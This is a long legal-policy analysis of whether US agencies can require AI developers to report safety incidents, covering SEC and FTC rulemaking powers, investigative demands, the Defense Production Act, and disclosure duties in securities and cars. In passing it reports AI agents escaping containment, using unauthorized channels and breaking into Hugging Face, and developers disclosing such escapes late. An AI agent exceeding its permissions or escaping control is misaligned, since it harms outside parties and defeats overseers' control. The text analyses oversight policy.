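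Engelhardt began with the word "define", which he read to mean that the SEC has to say which practice is fraudulent before it can prescribe means to prevent "such" a practice. He found the SEC's account of the fraud too vague. The SEC had also observed misconduct by only about 0.05% of managers. An AI rule could probably meet the requirement to define the fraud if it named a specific practice, such as "telling customers that an agent cannot reach the internet, when the developer knows that it has", instead of "lack of transparency about safety". Engelhardt was also stricter than the majority in *O'Hagan*, which thought that one rule could be defended as either a definition of fraud or a means of preventing it and didn't require the SEC to say which.

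Engelhardt next held that section 206(4) doesn't authorize the SEC to require disclosure and reporting. Other parts of the same act expressly provide for reports, so he inferred that Congress would have mentioned them here if it had wanted them. This is the most damaging part of the ruling for anyone who wants an AI rule, because the Securities Exchange Act contains express reporting provisions too. A decent reply is that section 14(e) also sits among express disclosure requirements for takeovers, yet the Supreme Court upheld a rule under it that made people disclose or abstain from trading. But the Court did not consider this objection, and people could obey that rule without disclosing anything.

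Engelhardt also found no "close nexus" between the rules and fraud. He thought the SEC had confused a lack of disclosure with deception. Failing to disclose something "cannot be deceptive" without a duty to disclose it, he reasoned, and a fund manager owes that duty to the fund, not to its investors.

This argument works against an agency that calls silence fraud, but it is weaker against one that concedes silence is lawful and wants to require disclosure because silence helps people lie. *O'Hagan* allows a rule against lawful conduct if the rule would prevent fraud. If the SEC could require only the disclosures that people already owed, its power to prevent fraud would add little to its power to punish it.

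The agency would still have to say which lies the disclosure would prevent. This is easy in the contradicted assurance case but not in the silent near miss, where the developer has made no claim. The agency could argue that a public report would keep the developer from making a false claim later, but that argument would let it demand practically anything from anyone, since any company might someday lie about a fact it now keeps to itself. Courts would look for a limit, and the natural one is to require that the company has already made a claim, at least by implication, that the missing facts would help people check.

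Some of the ruling applies only to private funds. Engelhardt stressed that Congress had deliberately exempted them from rules about their internal governance. Congress also decided when a private company must start reporting to the public, so an AI company could argue that a rule imposed through brokers would get around that decision. But Congress had exempted cities too, and Rule 15c2-12, which works through brokers, is still in force.

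The decision binds federal courts only in the Fifth Circuit's three states, but opponents of a new SEC rule can often arrange to sue there. The law let any affected party challenge the private fund rules in the circuit where it was based. One of the six groups, the National Association of Private Fund Managers, was incorporated in Texas, which was enough to bring the case there. The SEC did not take the case to the Supreme Court. *O'Hagan* remains binding everywhere, so another appeals court could read the same words more broadly.

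### The FTC's cigarette rule

The FTC's history with industry-wide disclosure rules is longer and closer to the AI question. In January 1964 the Surgeon General's committee reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. By June the FTC had issued a rule making it unfair and deceptive to sell cigarettes without a warning, on packages and in advertisements, that smoking is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases. The rule applied to every manufacturer, whatever its own advertisements had claimed.

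The manufacturers denied that the FTC had the power to make such rules, but Congress acted before any court could decide. A 1965 act replaced the rule with a milder label, "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", and required it only on packages. The act also stopped the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until the middle of 1969.

People who want an AI statute can point out that the dispute over agency power still ended in a statute, and that the statute was weaker than the FTC's rule. But Congress passed its act 13 months after the FTC issued the rule, and it might have taken far longer if the industry hadn't wanted protection from the FTC, so an agency rule can be useful even if it doesn't survive.

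The FTC's power to make rules came into question again over gasoline. In 1971 the commission required service stations to post octane ratings on their pumps, and refiners sued. In *National Petroleum Refiners Association v. FTC* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the commission could make binding rules under a short clause of the FTC Act. Here too, Congress eventually required the disclosure itself, in 1978.

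### Section 18 and the vocational schools

In 1975 Congress gave the FTC express power to make consumer protection rules, in section 18 of the FTC Act, and attached a demanding procedure to it. To adopt a rule, the FTC now has to:

1. publish an advance notice describing the problem and inviting alternatives;
2. publish a proposed rule, with reason to believe that the practice is prevalent;
3. hold an informal hearing if anyone asks for one, where parties can sometimes cross-examine witnesses;
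4. analyze costs, benefits and alternatives, both when it proposes the rule and when it adopts it, if the rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year;
5. explain in the final rule how widespread the practice is and why it is unfair or deceptive.

A court can set aside an FTC rule made under section 18 if substantial evidence doesn't support it. But a company that knowingly breaks such a rule can owe more than $50,000 per violation, even for a first offense.

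Section 18 lets the FTC "define with specificity" unfair or deceptive practices and add requirements to prevent them. The Second Circuit considered how this power applies to disclosure in *Katharine Gibbs School v. Federal Trade Commission* (1979). The case concerned an FTC rule for more than 7,000 private vocational and correspondence schools, some of which used high-pressure and misleading sales methods. The rule required the schools to give partial refunds to students who dropped out, allow 14 days for cancellation, and publish certain statistics.

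The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, set the rule aside. The court objected that the FTC had written a list of requirements and declared it unfair or deceptive to break them, instead of defining the sales practices it wanted to stop. The court also saw no rational connection between misleading sales methods and the refund rule, which cost a school money whenever a student left for any reason. Three judges dissented when the full court refused to rehear the case, objecting to discarding an industry-wide rule over specificity, according to the Second Circuit's *Katharine Gibbs School v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980).

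The judges did approve one of the disclosures, which required schools to tell new students what share of earlier students had graduated. The FTC had found that most schools didn't publish their graduation rates, not that many lied about them. But students needed the rates to judge claims about jobs, and the Second Circuit accepted the requirement as a proper way to prevent deception. This is probably the best precedent for a compulsory safety report, because it required companies to reveal a fact that most had not published. The court's reasoning still depends, however, on the claims schools were making about jobs.

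A disclosure about job placement failed because the required figure would have misled people. Schools had to count as unplaced any graduate they couldn't contact or who hadn't looked for work. One school would have had to report a rate of 5.8%, even though 54% of the graduates who answered its questions had found jobs, or 80% counting the self-employed.

A rule that made AI developers publish how many times their agents had escaped could have the same defect. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more escapes than one that doesn't, so the most careful company might report the worst figure. The FTC would also have to require context, such as how many test runs the developer checked and what it counted as an escape.

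### What an FTC rule for AI could require

Suppose the FTC defined a deceptive practice as selling an AI agent as securely contained while hiding a known escape. To prevent this, the FTC could require every developer that makes such a claim to publish its record of escapes. The rule would follow the reasoning that the Second Circuit accepted for graduation rates. It would cover claims contradicted by an escape, but not a near miss at a developer that had made no such claim. A developer could also avoid the rule by dropping the claim, as it can with fraud law generally.

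An unfairness rule might reach further because it doesn't depend on what a company has said. The FTC could define the unfair practice as running powerful agents without adequate controls when an escape is likely to injure outsiders, and it could require incident reports to help prevent that practice. The cases reported in 2026, including OpenAI's 80 or so, would help the agency show that the practice is prevalent. This is the most promising way to use existing law for near misses that a company has said nothing about.

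The FTC would still have to show that reporting an escape makes the next one less likely. That is plausible, since other developers could fix the same weakness, but the vocational schools case shows that a court will want evidence of the connection. A reporting rule would also apparently be the FTC's first use of section 18 to impose a general duty to report incidents. Its existing breach notification rules, for health apps and financial companies, rest on separate acts of Congress that address those industries.

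Writing a new rule would also take years. The FTC began work in October 2019 on a rule to make subscriptions easier to cancel and adopted it in October 2024. The rule would also have required sellers to disclose important terms before taking a customer's billing details. In July 2025, days before most of it was to take effect, the Eighth Circuit federal appeals court struck it down in *Custom Communications v. FTC*. The FTC had skipped the preliminary analysis required for rules with larger economic effects because it first estimated this rule's yearly effect at less than $100 million. When its own hearing officer found that the effect would be larger, the FTC did only the final analysis. The court held that this had deprived companies of a chance to comment on the alternatives. It didn't decide whether the FTC could require the disclosures.

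An AI rule that covered six developers might stay below the threshold if it cost them an average of less than about $16.7 million each. But the FTC has to consider effects on the economy, not just the cost of filing reports, and after the 2025 ruling it would be wise to do the preliminary analysis anyway.

### Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now have to decide for themselves what the statute means. The SEC had lost the private funds case 23 days earlier, so that decision did not rely on *Loper Bright*.

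*Loper Bright* weakens *O'Hagan* as a precedent for new rules. Ginsburg cited *Chevron* when she gave "controlling weight" to the SEC's judgment that its rule was reasonably designed to prevent fraud. The insider trading rule still stands, since the Court said in *Loper Bright* that it was not overturning earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*. But an agency defending an AI rule could no longer expect courts to give the same weight to its view of how far its power extends.

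A court might still give some respect to the agency's choice of means. The Court recognized in *Loper Bright* that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to define a term or by using a word like "reasonable". Judges then decide where the discretion ends and check that the agency reasoned properly within it. The phrase "define, and prescribe means reasonably designed to prevent" looks like such a grant. A court would probably decide for itself whether the power includes compulsory disclosure and, if it does, defer somewhat to the agency on which incidents companies must report and how soon.

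Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), after the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a rarely used provision to push power companies away from coal. The Court counted it against the agency that Congress had repeatedly considered similar programs and declined to adopt them. Opponents of an AI rule would make the same argument if the FTC claimed a new power over AI under a 1975 statute while Congress was debating bills on the subject.

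The doctrine is a weaker objection to a reporting rule than to most AI regulation, because a duty to report incidents doesn't restrict what a developer builds or releases. If reporting cost six developers $10 million a year each, the $60 million total would be about 1% of what the SEC expected its private fund rules to cost. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the Fifth Circuit did not invoke the doctrine even against those rules. It didn't need to, because it had already found that the statute gave the SEC no such power. A broader AI rule that made developers submit test results before releasing a model would be much more vulnerable to the objection, since it could delay products worth billions of dollars and would look like a licensing system.

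## Government demands for information that need no proof of fraud

An agency can order a company to answer questions without writing a rule or showing that anyone has broken the law. The table compares the methods US officials have used or proposed for getting answers from AI developers.

| Route | Legal basis | Who has to answer | Continuing duty? | Do outsiders see the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
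| FTC civil investigative demand | Section 20, FTC Act | Anyone who may have relevant information | No | Rarely, unless the FTC sues |
| FTC study order | Section 6(b), FTC Act | Most businesses | Possible | In a general report, without trade secrets |
| Defense Production Act report | Section 705 of that act | Any person, for national defense purposes | Possible | Normally not |
| FCC disclosure standard | Doubtful | Unsettled | Yes, if adopted | Unsettled |
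| White House instruction of October 2026 | None cited | "All" AI companies | Yes, according to officials | Officials expect it |

### The FTC's powers

Under section 20 of the FTC Act, the FTC can send a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, to anyone who may have information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. The recipient may have to hand over documents, answer written questions or testify under oath. Under section 6(b), the FTC can order companies to file reports about their business and practices even if it doesn't suspect a violation.

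The Supreme Court set the standard for such orders in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had ordered a group of salt producers to stop fixing prices and later told them to report how they were complying. Two of them refused, objecting that the FTC had accused them of nothing and was on a fishing expedition. Justice Robert Jackson ruled that they had to comply even if it was. He compared the agency to a grand jury, which may investigate because it suspects a violation or merely because it wants assurance that there is none. An order is valid if the agency has authority over the subject, the questions aren't too vague, and the answers are reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

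A developer that receives a civil investigative demand can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw it. If the developer still refuses to answer, the FTC has to go to court, and the developer risks punishment for contempt only if it then disobeys the judge. Judges seldom side with the recipient, but in August 2025 one temporarily blocked a demand to Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, after finding that the FTC had probably sent it in retaliation for the group's reporting.

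### The demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

On October 14, 2026, the day eight states sued OpenAI, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, each reportedly more than 50 pages long. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the FTC wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and content about privacy policies. It also plans to question the companies' top executives. Any testimony would go to the FTC's own investigators. The FTC cannot make the companies testify before Congress, although CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* suggests that it could.

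The FTC intends to send demands to outside organizations later, reportedly including METR, the research group that studied the Hugging Face intrusion alongside OpenAI. This could be valuable because METR has evidence not written by OpenAI. Such demands could also make developers more careful about what they show outside researchers, who generally depend on them for access.

The FTC can't publish most of what it collects. Documents from an investigation are exempt from public records requests, and the FTC may not release trade secrets or confidential business information. Outsiders usually see the evidence only if the FTC sues and uses it in court. In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information about ChatGPT's false statements about real people and about a leak of user data. The public learned of the demand because The Washington Post obtained a copy. The FTC has apparently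 never announced a result.

Congress can get around this confidentiality because the FTC can't withhold its files from a congressional committee that asks for them. Committees can also issue their own subpoenas and publish what they receive. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that their oversight agenda will include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. A committee needs a legislative purpose for its questions, which should be easy to show while Congress is considering AI bills. But committees choose their subjects for political reasons and may lose interest after the next election.

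### Regular reports under section 6(b)

The FTC has used section 6(b) on AI developers. In January 2024 it ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to answer questions about their investments and partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. In September 2025 it sent orders about companion chatbots to seven companies, not including Anthropic. Jacobs, in *FTC investigates OpenAI, Meta, Google over potential chatbot harm*, writes that the FTC asked how the companies design their chatbots' personas, what they do to prevent harm, and how they make money from users' engagement.

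Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more companies, and approval usually takes months. Investigations of particular companies are exempt, but section 6(b) studies generally are not, so the FTC often sends nine orders or fewer to avoid the delay. This limit would hardly matter for a study of frontier developers, since only six companies signed the White House Accord.

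Section 6(b) also allows the FTC to require "annual or special" reports, so an order can create something close to a standing duty. In the 1970s the FTC made about 450 large manufacturers report their finances separately for each line of business, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the program in 1978. The FTC has also collected sales and advertising figures from the major cigarette makers for decades and published the totals. It could order each frontier developer to report every case in the past year in which an agent exceeded its permissions, without needing a misleading statement or the years of procedure that a rule under section 18 requires.

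This is probably the strongest argument that existing law is enough, at least if the aim is to inform the government. But the statutory penalty for ignoring a section 6(b) order is only about $700 a day, or roughly $255,000 a year, so in practice the FTC would need a court order to make a rich company comply. The FTC can also be slow to publish what it learns. In December 2020 it ordered social media and video companies to answer questions about their data practices, and it published its report in September 2024. A later FTC chairman could also stop issuing these orders.

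### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is best known for letting the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers. Section 705 also lets the president demand reports and records "necessary or appropriate" to administering the act, including information for studies of whether American industry can meet the country's defense needs. Anyone who willfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

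In October 2023 President Biden used this power in an executive order on AI. He directed the Commerce Department to collect reports "on an ongoing basis" from companies that were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training threshold in about 12 days. The following January, Boak (2024) wrote in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the reports were about to start.

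The Commerce Department initially collected this information through a survey. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to notify it every quarter of any large training run or cluster they had under way or planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. It knew of no more than 15 companies that the rule would cover. It never completed the rule, and President Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

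No court ruled on whether the act allowed any of this. Those who think it did can point to the breadth of section 705 and to the act's definition of national defense, which includes homeland security and critical infrastructure protection. The Commerce Department has long used the same power to survey industries such as shipbuilding and semiconductors. If the armed forces rely on AI models, the government has a reason to ask whether the models work and whether a foreign state could steal them.

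The opposing argument is that Congress wrote the act to secure supplies. The government surveys steel mills, for example, to learn how much steel it can get in a war. Critics said Biden's order used the same words to supervise the safety of a commercial product that the government wasn't short of. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself whether safety reports are "necessary or appropriate" to administering a law about production. It would probably allow questions about stolen models or cyberattack capabilities, which bear directly on defense, but probably not questions about a chatbot's effect on children. Questions about a model's escape during testing fall between the two, though the government would have a better case if the military used that model.

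In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's department warned that it might invoke the act to get broader use of Anthropic's technology. Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer quoted in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), said that the government had never used the act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe. Asking for test results is a more modest use, and a future president could order it again without new legislation. But a later president could repeal that order too, and most of the act lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it. The public would see little of this information, because the government generally has to keep a company's answers secret if the company asks.

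### The FCC and a federal disclosure standard

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws he considered onerous. He directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks and broadcasting, to look into a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026). The FCC has apparently not adopted one.

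The FCC's authority to do so is weak. Three months before the order, it had opened an inquiry, mainly into state and local rules that delay the building of telecom networks, and asked whether state AI laws might be part of the problem. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, replied that the FCC had no jurisdiction over such laws. Section 253 of the Communications Act lets it override state rules that effectively prevent companies from providing telecom service, and they argued that this has nothing to do with "decisions made by software". INCOMPAS, a trade association that supported the inquiry, defended it partly because it "does not regulate AI models writ large", which a disclosure standard for AI models would do.

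Section 253 also only removes state rules, so the FCC would need separate authority to demand reports. Its strongest powers cover telecommunications carriers, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court held that even companies selling internet access aren't carriers. A chatbot that people use over the internet is even less like a telephone company.

*Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) is perhaps the FCC's best precedent. The D.C. Circuit upheld a rule that made internet providers publish how they manage their networks. It accepted the FCC's reliance on a provision about barriers to small businesses in "information services", a category that may well include chatbots. The FCC could argue that it needs disclosures from AI developers to find similar barriers. But a duty to report escaped AI agents has little to do with small businesses entering a market, and *Mozilla* did not involve an AI company. The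 decision also undermines the main purpose of Trump's directive. The court refused to let the FCC block all state net neutrality laws, because an agency can't override the states in an area it has no power to regulate.

Trump also told the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state AI laws, which led to the commission's July 2026 proposal on steered outputs. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, argues that the FTC faces a similar obstacle, since courts presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it made that clear. The 23 attorneys general concluded in their FCC filing that Congress should decide whether to override state AI laws (Cozen O'Connor, *Bipartisan AGs Urge FCC To Refrain From Preempting State AI Laws*, 2026).

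### The White House instruction

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic told the Super Intelligence Force about the visa applications and other incidents. The task force's leaders gave Axios a statement the same day, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed in full. The officials wrote that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, calling this "not optional" but "a critical national security obligation". They also told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organizations and the public.

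They cited no statute, regulation or executive order, mentioning only Trump's creation of the task force and a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, evidently the voluntary Accord. They didn't define an incident or name an office to receive the reports, and they were unclear about penalties, as Curi and colleagues note.

Calling something a national security obligation doesn't make it legally binding. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The leaders of a task force can hardly have more authority than the president who appointed them. A developer would therefore not break the law merely by ignoring the October statement.

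It might still be unwise to ignore it. The FTC's chairman is one of the task force's leaders, and the FTC sent its demands to Anthropic and OpenAI five days later. The administration has also shown that it will press developers by other means. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking them to volunteer their most capable models for up to 30 days of government testing before release. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in that order authorizes mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. Later that month, however, the government used export controls against Anthropic, and Insurance Journal (2026) described the move as creating the licensing regime that the order had disclaimed. An official who can withhold a license can ask for almost any information before granting it. But the terms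 of such bargains may remain secret. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), the administration had not published its framework as of mid-October, so it was unclear which models were covered.

Officials have since treated mandatory reporting as an open question. On October 16, three federal agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) issued the guidance that defines a control incident, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It advises developers to notify the government, coordinate with affected parties and share information publicly, but all ten of its practices are voluntary. The task force had held its first formal meeting the day before. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules, though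 it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

The task force's charter proposes examining whether developers should be legally required to notify the government of such events, according to Hindustan Times. This suggests that they are not already required to. The task force's report to Trump is also supposed to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. It is due on February 1, 2027 if the 120 days began when Trump announced the task force, or on February 12 if they began with the first meeting. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, has cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, MeriTalk (2026) reports. Another of its leaders, Scott Kupor, wants the government to be able to check companies'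 safety claims, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

By November the task force had also recommended that agencies give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report cybersecurity incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push, Tariff Extensions* (2026). Accounts differ on who would benefit. Newsroom America and Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describe relief for victims of AI-driven attacks, while Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes a way to get AI companies to report. If the relief covered only victims, Hugging Face would benefit but OpenAI would not. If it covered developers, the government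 might hear about more escapes, but agencies would give up some of the enforcement the administration relies on when it argues that existing law is enough.

### Asking about a silent near miss

In the silent near miss scenario, the FTC can lawfully ask the developer whether any of its agents have escaped. Under *Morton Salt*, the question only has to be relevant and within the FTC's authority, and a policy of silence does not excuse a company from answering a direct question from the government. A developer that lied in its answer could be committing a crime.

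But the agency has to think to ask. The FTC sent its October demands 85 days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion, and more than four months after an OpenAI team first saw an agent using an unauthorized channel. In May the FTC had no particular reason to inquire. OpenAI and other developers have often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model, according to a security company executive writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The FTC couldn't have asked about either breach specifically until someone else had noticed it.

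Regular reports would help, but not quickly. If escapes are equally likely on any day of the year, an annual report under section 6(b) would describe one about six months afterward on average, plus the time allowed for filing. The Commerce Department's quarterly schedule would have been faster but still too slow in OpenAI's case. OpenAI's notification for the second quarter of 2026 would have been due in mid-July, just after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. The company would then have had up to 30 days to answer any follow-up questions from the department. Those answers might not have helped much either, because OpenAI's leaders didn't yet understand the problem.

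The FTC could try to shorten the delay by using section 6(b) to order developers to file a "special" report within, for example, three days of any escape. The wording arguably allows this, but the FTC has mostly used the section to study industries, and a developer could argue that an order triggered by future events is in effect a rule made without the procedure in section 18. The order would also bind only the companies that received it, so a new developer, or one the FTC had overlooked, could leave its escapes unreported until it received an order.

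Investigative demands are better suited to finding out what happened in an incident the government already knows about. An incident notice written within a few days is likely to be short and partly wrong. With a demand, investigators can get logs, internal messages and sworn testimony about who knew what, and compare them with what the company has published. But if nobody outside the company has heard of a near miss, investigators would need an earlier notice to know where to look.

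## Fraud law and disclosure statutes in other industries

Several other industries must warn the government or the public early about dangers. In most of them, a general law against deception or carelessness came first, and a reporting duty followed after a disaster exposed gaps in that law. Many of the reports go to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

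| Duty | What triggers a report | Recipient | Deadline | Public? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports (1934, extended 1964) | A stock exchange listing, or enough assets and shareholders | SEC | Quarterly and yearly; four business days for some events | Yes | Fines, investor suits, prison for willful violations |
| Carmakers' early warning data (2000) | Death and injury claims, complaints, warranty claims | NHTSA | 60 days after each quarter | Partly | Fines, capped at more than $130 million; prison for some lies |
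| Automated vehicle crashes (2021, amended 2025) | A crash with the automation on, or on within the previous 30 seconds | NHTSA | Five days if serious; monthly for lesser crashes of driverless systems | Mostly | The same fines |
| Side effects of medicines | A serious reaction that the label doesn't mention | FDA | 15 days | Yes, without names | Criminal fines, court orders |
| Drug trial results (2007) | The end of data collection for the trial's main outcome | A public website | Usually one year | Yes | Daily fines after a formal notice; loss of federal grants |
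| Mine safety records (2010) | Serious violations, danger orders, deaths | Investors, through SEC filings | With each quarterly and annual report | Yes | SEC enforcement |
| Cyber incidents (2022, not yet in force) | A substantial incident, or a ransom payment | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom | No | Subpoena, then contempt of court |
| Aviation near misses (1976) | Nothing compulsory | NASA | 10 days, to qualify for immunity | Yes, without names | None |

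### Securities and the choice of 1933

New York's Martin Act of 1921 was an antifraud law that did not come with a general disclosure duty. According to a memo filed with the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (1921), the attorney general could act only if it appeared that someone was selling securities by fraud or was about to. He could then demand a sworn statement, subpoena witnesses and account books, and ask a court to stop the sales. The memo mentions no routine reports from sellers who were not under suspicion.

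Doerfer (1934), in *The Federal Securities Act of 1933*, explained why such laws had failed. Swindlers faced punishment only "if and when caught". A promoter could sell across state lines without entering the buyer's state, which then couldn't extradite him because he had never fled from it. A buyer who sued for deceit had to prove that the seller meant to deceive, and might lose if the false prospectus had been addressed to somebody else. Buyers who won often found that the seller had no money. According to Time's *Caveat Venditor*, federal prosecutors had to rely on the roundabout charge of using the mails to defraud. The article also reported a government expert's estimate that half of the $50 billion in securities sold over the previous 13 years were "undesirable" or worse.

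Congress responded with the Securities Act of 1933, which borrowed from British company law and required sellers to publish specified facts before a sale. The FTC administered the act for the first year, before the SEC existed. In a speech that year, now in the SEC's archive, an official explained that the act gave the commission no power to judge whether an investment was sound. A company could sell even the most speculative shares, as long as buyers could see that they were speculative.

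In *Protecting the Investor* (1934), William O. Douglas, a law professor who later chaired the SEC and joined the Supreme Court, gave two reasons to expect this to work. Some frauds would fail if the facts were public. Also, although most investors would never read a registration statement, experts would, and their judgment would affect the price. AI test results would presumably work similarly, since outside researchers could interpret them even though few customers could.

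Congress both banned fraud and required disclosure in the securities statutes of the 1930s because it had concluded that fraud law alone was not enough. The dispute about AI is over whether to do the same. Platt (2024) argues from archival records that a mid-level official invented the disclosure system companies actually followed in that decade, defying what the legislation had directed. If so, who runs an AI reporting system may matter as much as who drafts the statute.

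Economists later questioned whether compulsory disclosure had helped at all. George Stigler compared new shares sold in 1923–1928 with those sold in 1949–1955 and concluded in 1964 that the 1933 Act had made no important difference to their quality. Seligman (2024), a historian of the SEC, replies that Stigler's test supports the opposite conclusion once his errors are corrected. By Stigler's own recalculation, the later shares did better relative to the market in four of the five years after issue, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. Their prices also varied less. Stigler thought this was because the SEC had kept risky companies out, while his critics thought investors had learned which companies were risky and avoided them.

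A 1964 law provided a better test. It extended the rules for exchange-listed companies to larger companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers. The law applied to companies with $1 million in assets and 750 shareholders, and the shareholder threshold fell to 500 two years later. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) sorted about 1,200 over-the-counter companies by size and by whether they already filed reports with the SEC. They compared each group's share returns with those of similar listed companies, which the law did not affect.

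Shares of the companies facing the most new disclosure outperformed those of their listed counterparts by between 11.5% and 22.1% from January 1963 to November 1965, while Congress was passing the law and companies were starting to comply. In the ten weeks around the news that a company had complied, its shares rose about 3.5% more than expected. Greenstone and colleagues take this as evidence that disclosure made managers focus more on shareholders. They can't rule out that managers lost as much as shareholders gained, in which case society was no better off.

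Battalio, Hatch and Loughran (2011), in *Who benefited from the disclosure mandates of the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments?*, dispute the finding. They report that most of the companies in the earlier studies were already giving investors financial information. They also looked at companies that moved from the over-the-counter market to the New York Stock Exchange, where disclosure was already compulsory. After 1964, over-the-counter companies had to disclose too, so if investors valued the new rules, the move should have brought a smaller gain than before. They found no significant difference. The economic evidence for the 1964 law is therefore suggestive at best.

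Both studies measure what disclosure is worth to shareholders, but the people who matter most in the AI debate are outsiders whom a developer's systems might harm. The argument against compulsory disclosure is that companies will publish any fact investors want badly enough, because investors would otherwise pay less for their shares. That argument is reasonable for investors, but a firm whose servers an escaped agent might damage doesn't own the developer's shares, so it can't press for a warning by paying less for them.

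### Cars

Before 2000, a carmaker or tire maker that decided one of its products had a safety defect had to tell NHTSA and recall it. This rule was weak because a company could collect complaints, lawsuits and warranty claims for years without deciding that they amounted to a defect.

Firestone tires on Ford Explorers showed how dangerous this could be. The treads peeled off at speed and the cars rolled over. Ford began replacing the tires in Saudi Arabia in 1999, but American law didn't require it to tell NHTSA about replacements abroad. Private lawsuits didn't alert the agency either. According to a 2001 New York Times investigation, lawyers suing Firestone had spotted the pattern by 1996 but didn't tell NHTSA because they feared an inconclusive inquiry would hurt their cases. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2000, and Firestone recalled 14.4 million tires that August. NHTSA eventually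 linked the tires to 271 deaths in the United States.

Congress passed the TREAD Act within three months of the recall. Manufacturers must now send NHTSA claims, complaints and field reports every quarter, whether or not they think anything is wrong, and report safety campaigns they conduct abroad. An executive who lies to NHTSA to hide a defect that kills someone can go to prison for up to 15 years, but a safe harbor protects people who promptly correct a false report.

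Early warning reporting by carmakers has had mixed results. GM sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position and disable the airbags. It filed early warning reports throughout. In 2007 NHTSA staff proposed an investigation, but the agency declined to open one. GM began its recall only in 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million, partly for leaving 1,729 death and injury claims out of its reports over 11 years. That June the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA did little to check the data that manufacturers sent. A reporting duty is evidently much less effective if nobody verifies or reads the reports.

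But the duty to report did change what prosecutors could do afterwards. In 2015, GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case over the switch. Prosecutors had charged it with wire fraud, for misleading customers, and with concealing the defect from NHTSA. They could bring the second charge because the law required GM to report the defect to NHTSA.

NHTSA did not need a new act of Congress to require crash reports for automated vehicles. In June 2021 it used its general power under vehicle safety law to investigate and demand reports, ordering more than 100 named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving driverless systems or advanced driver assistance. The FTC might attempt a similar order for "special" reports under section 6(b), and NHTSA's order is probably the best real example for people who think existing law is enough. However, NHTSA was acting under a statute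 devoted to vehicle safety, while the FTC would have to derive an AI safety mandate from the words "unfair" and "deceptive".

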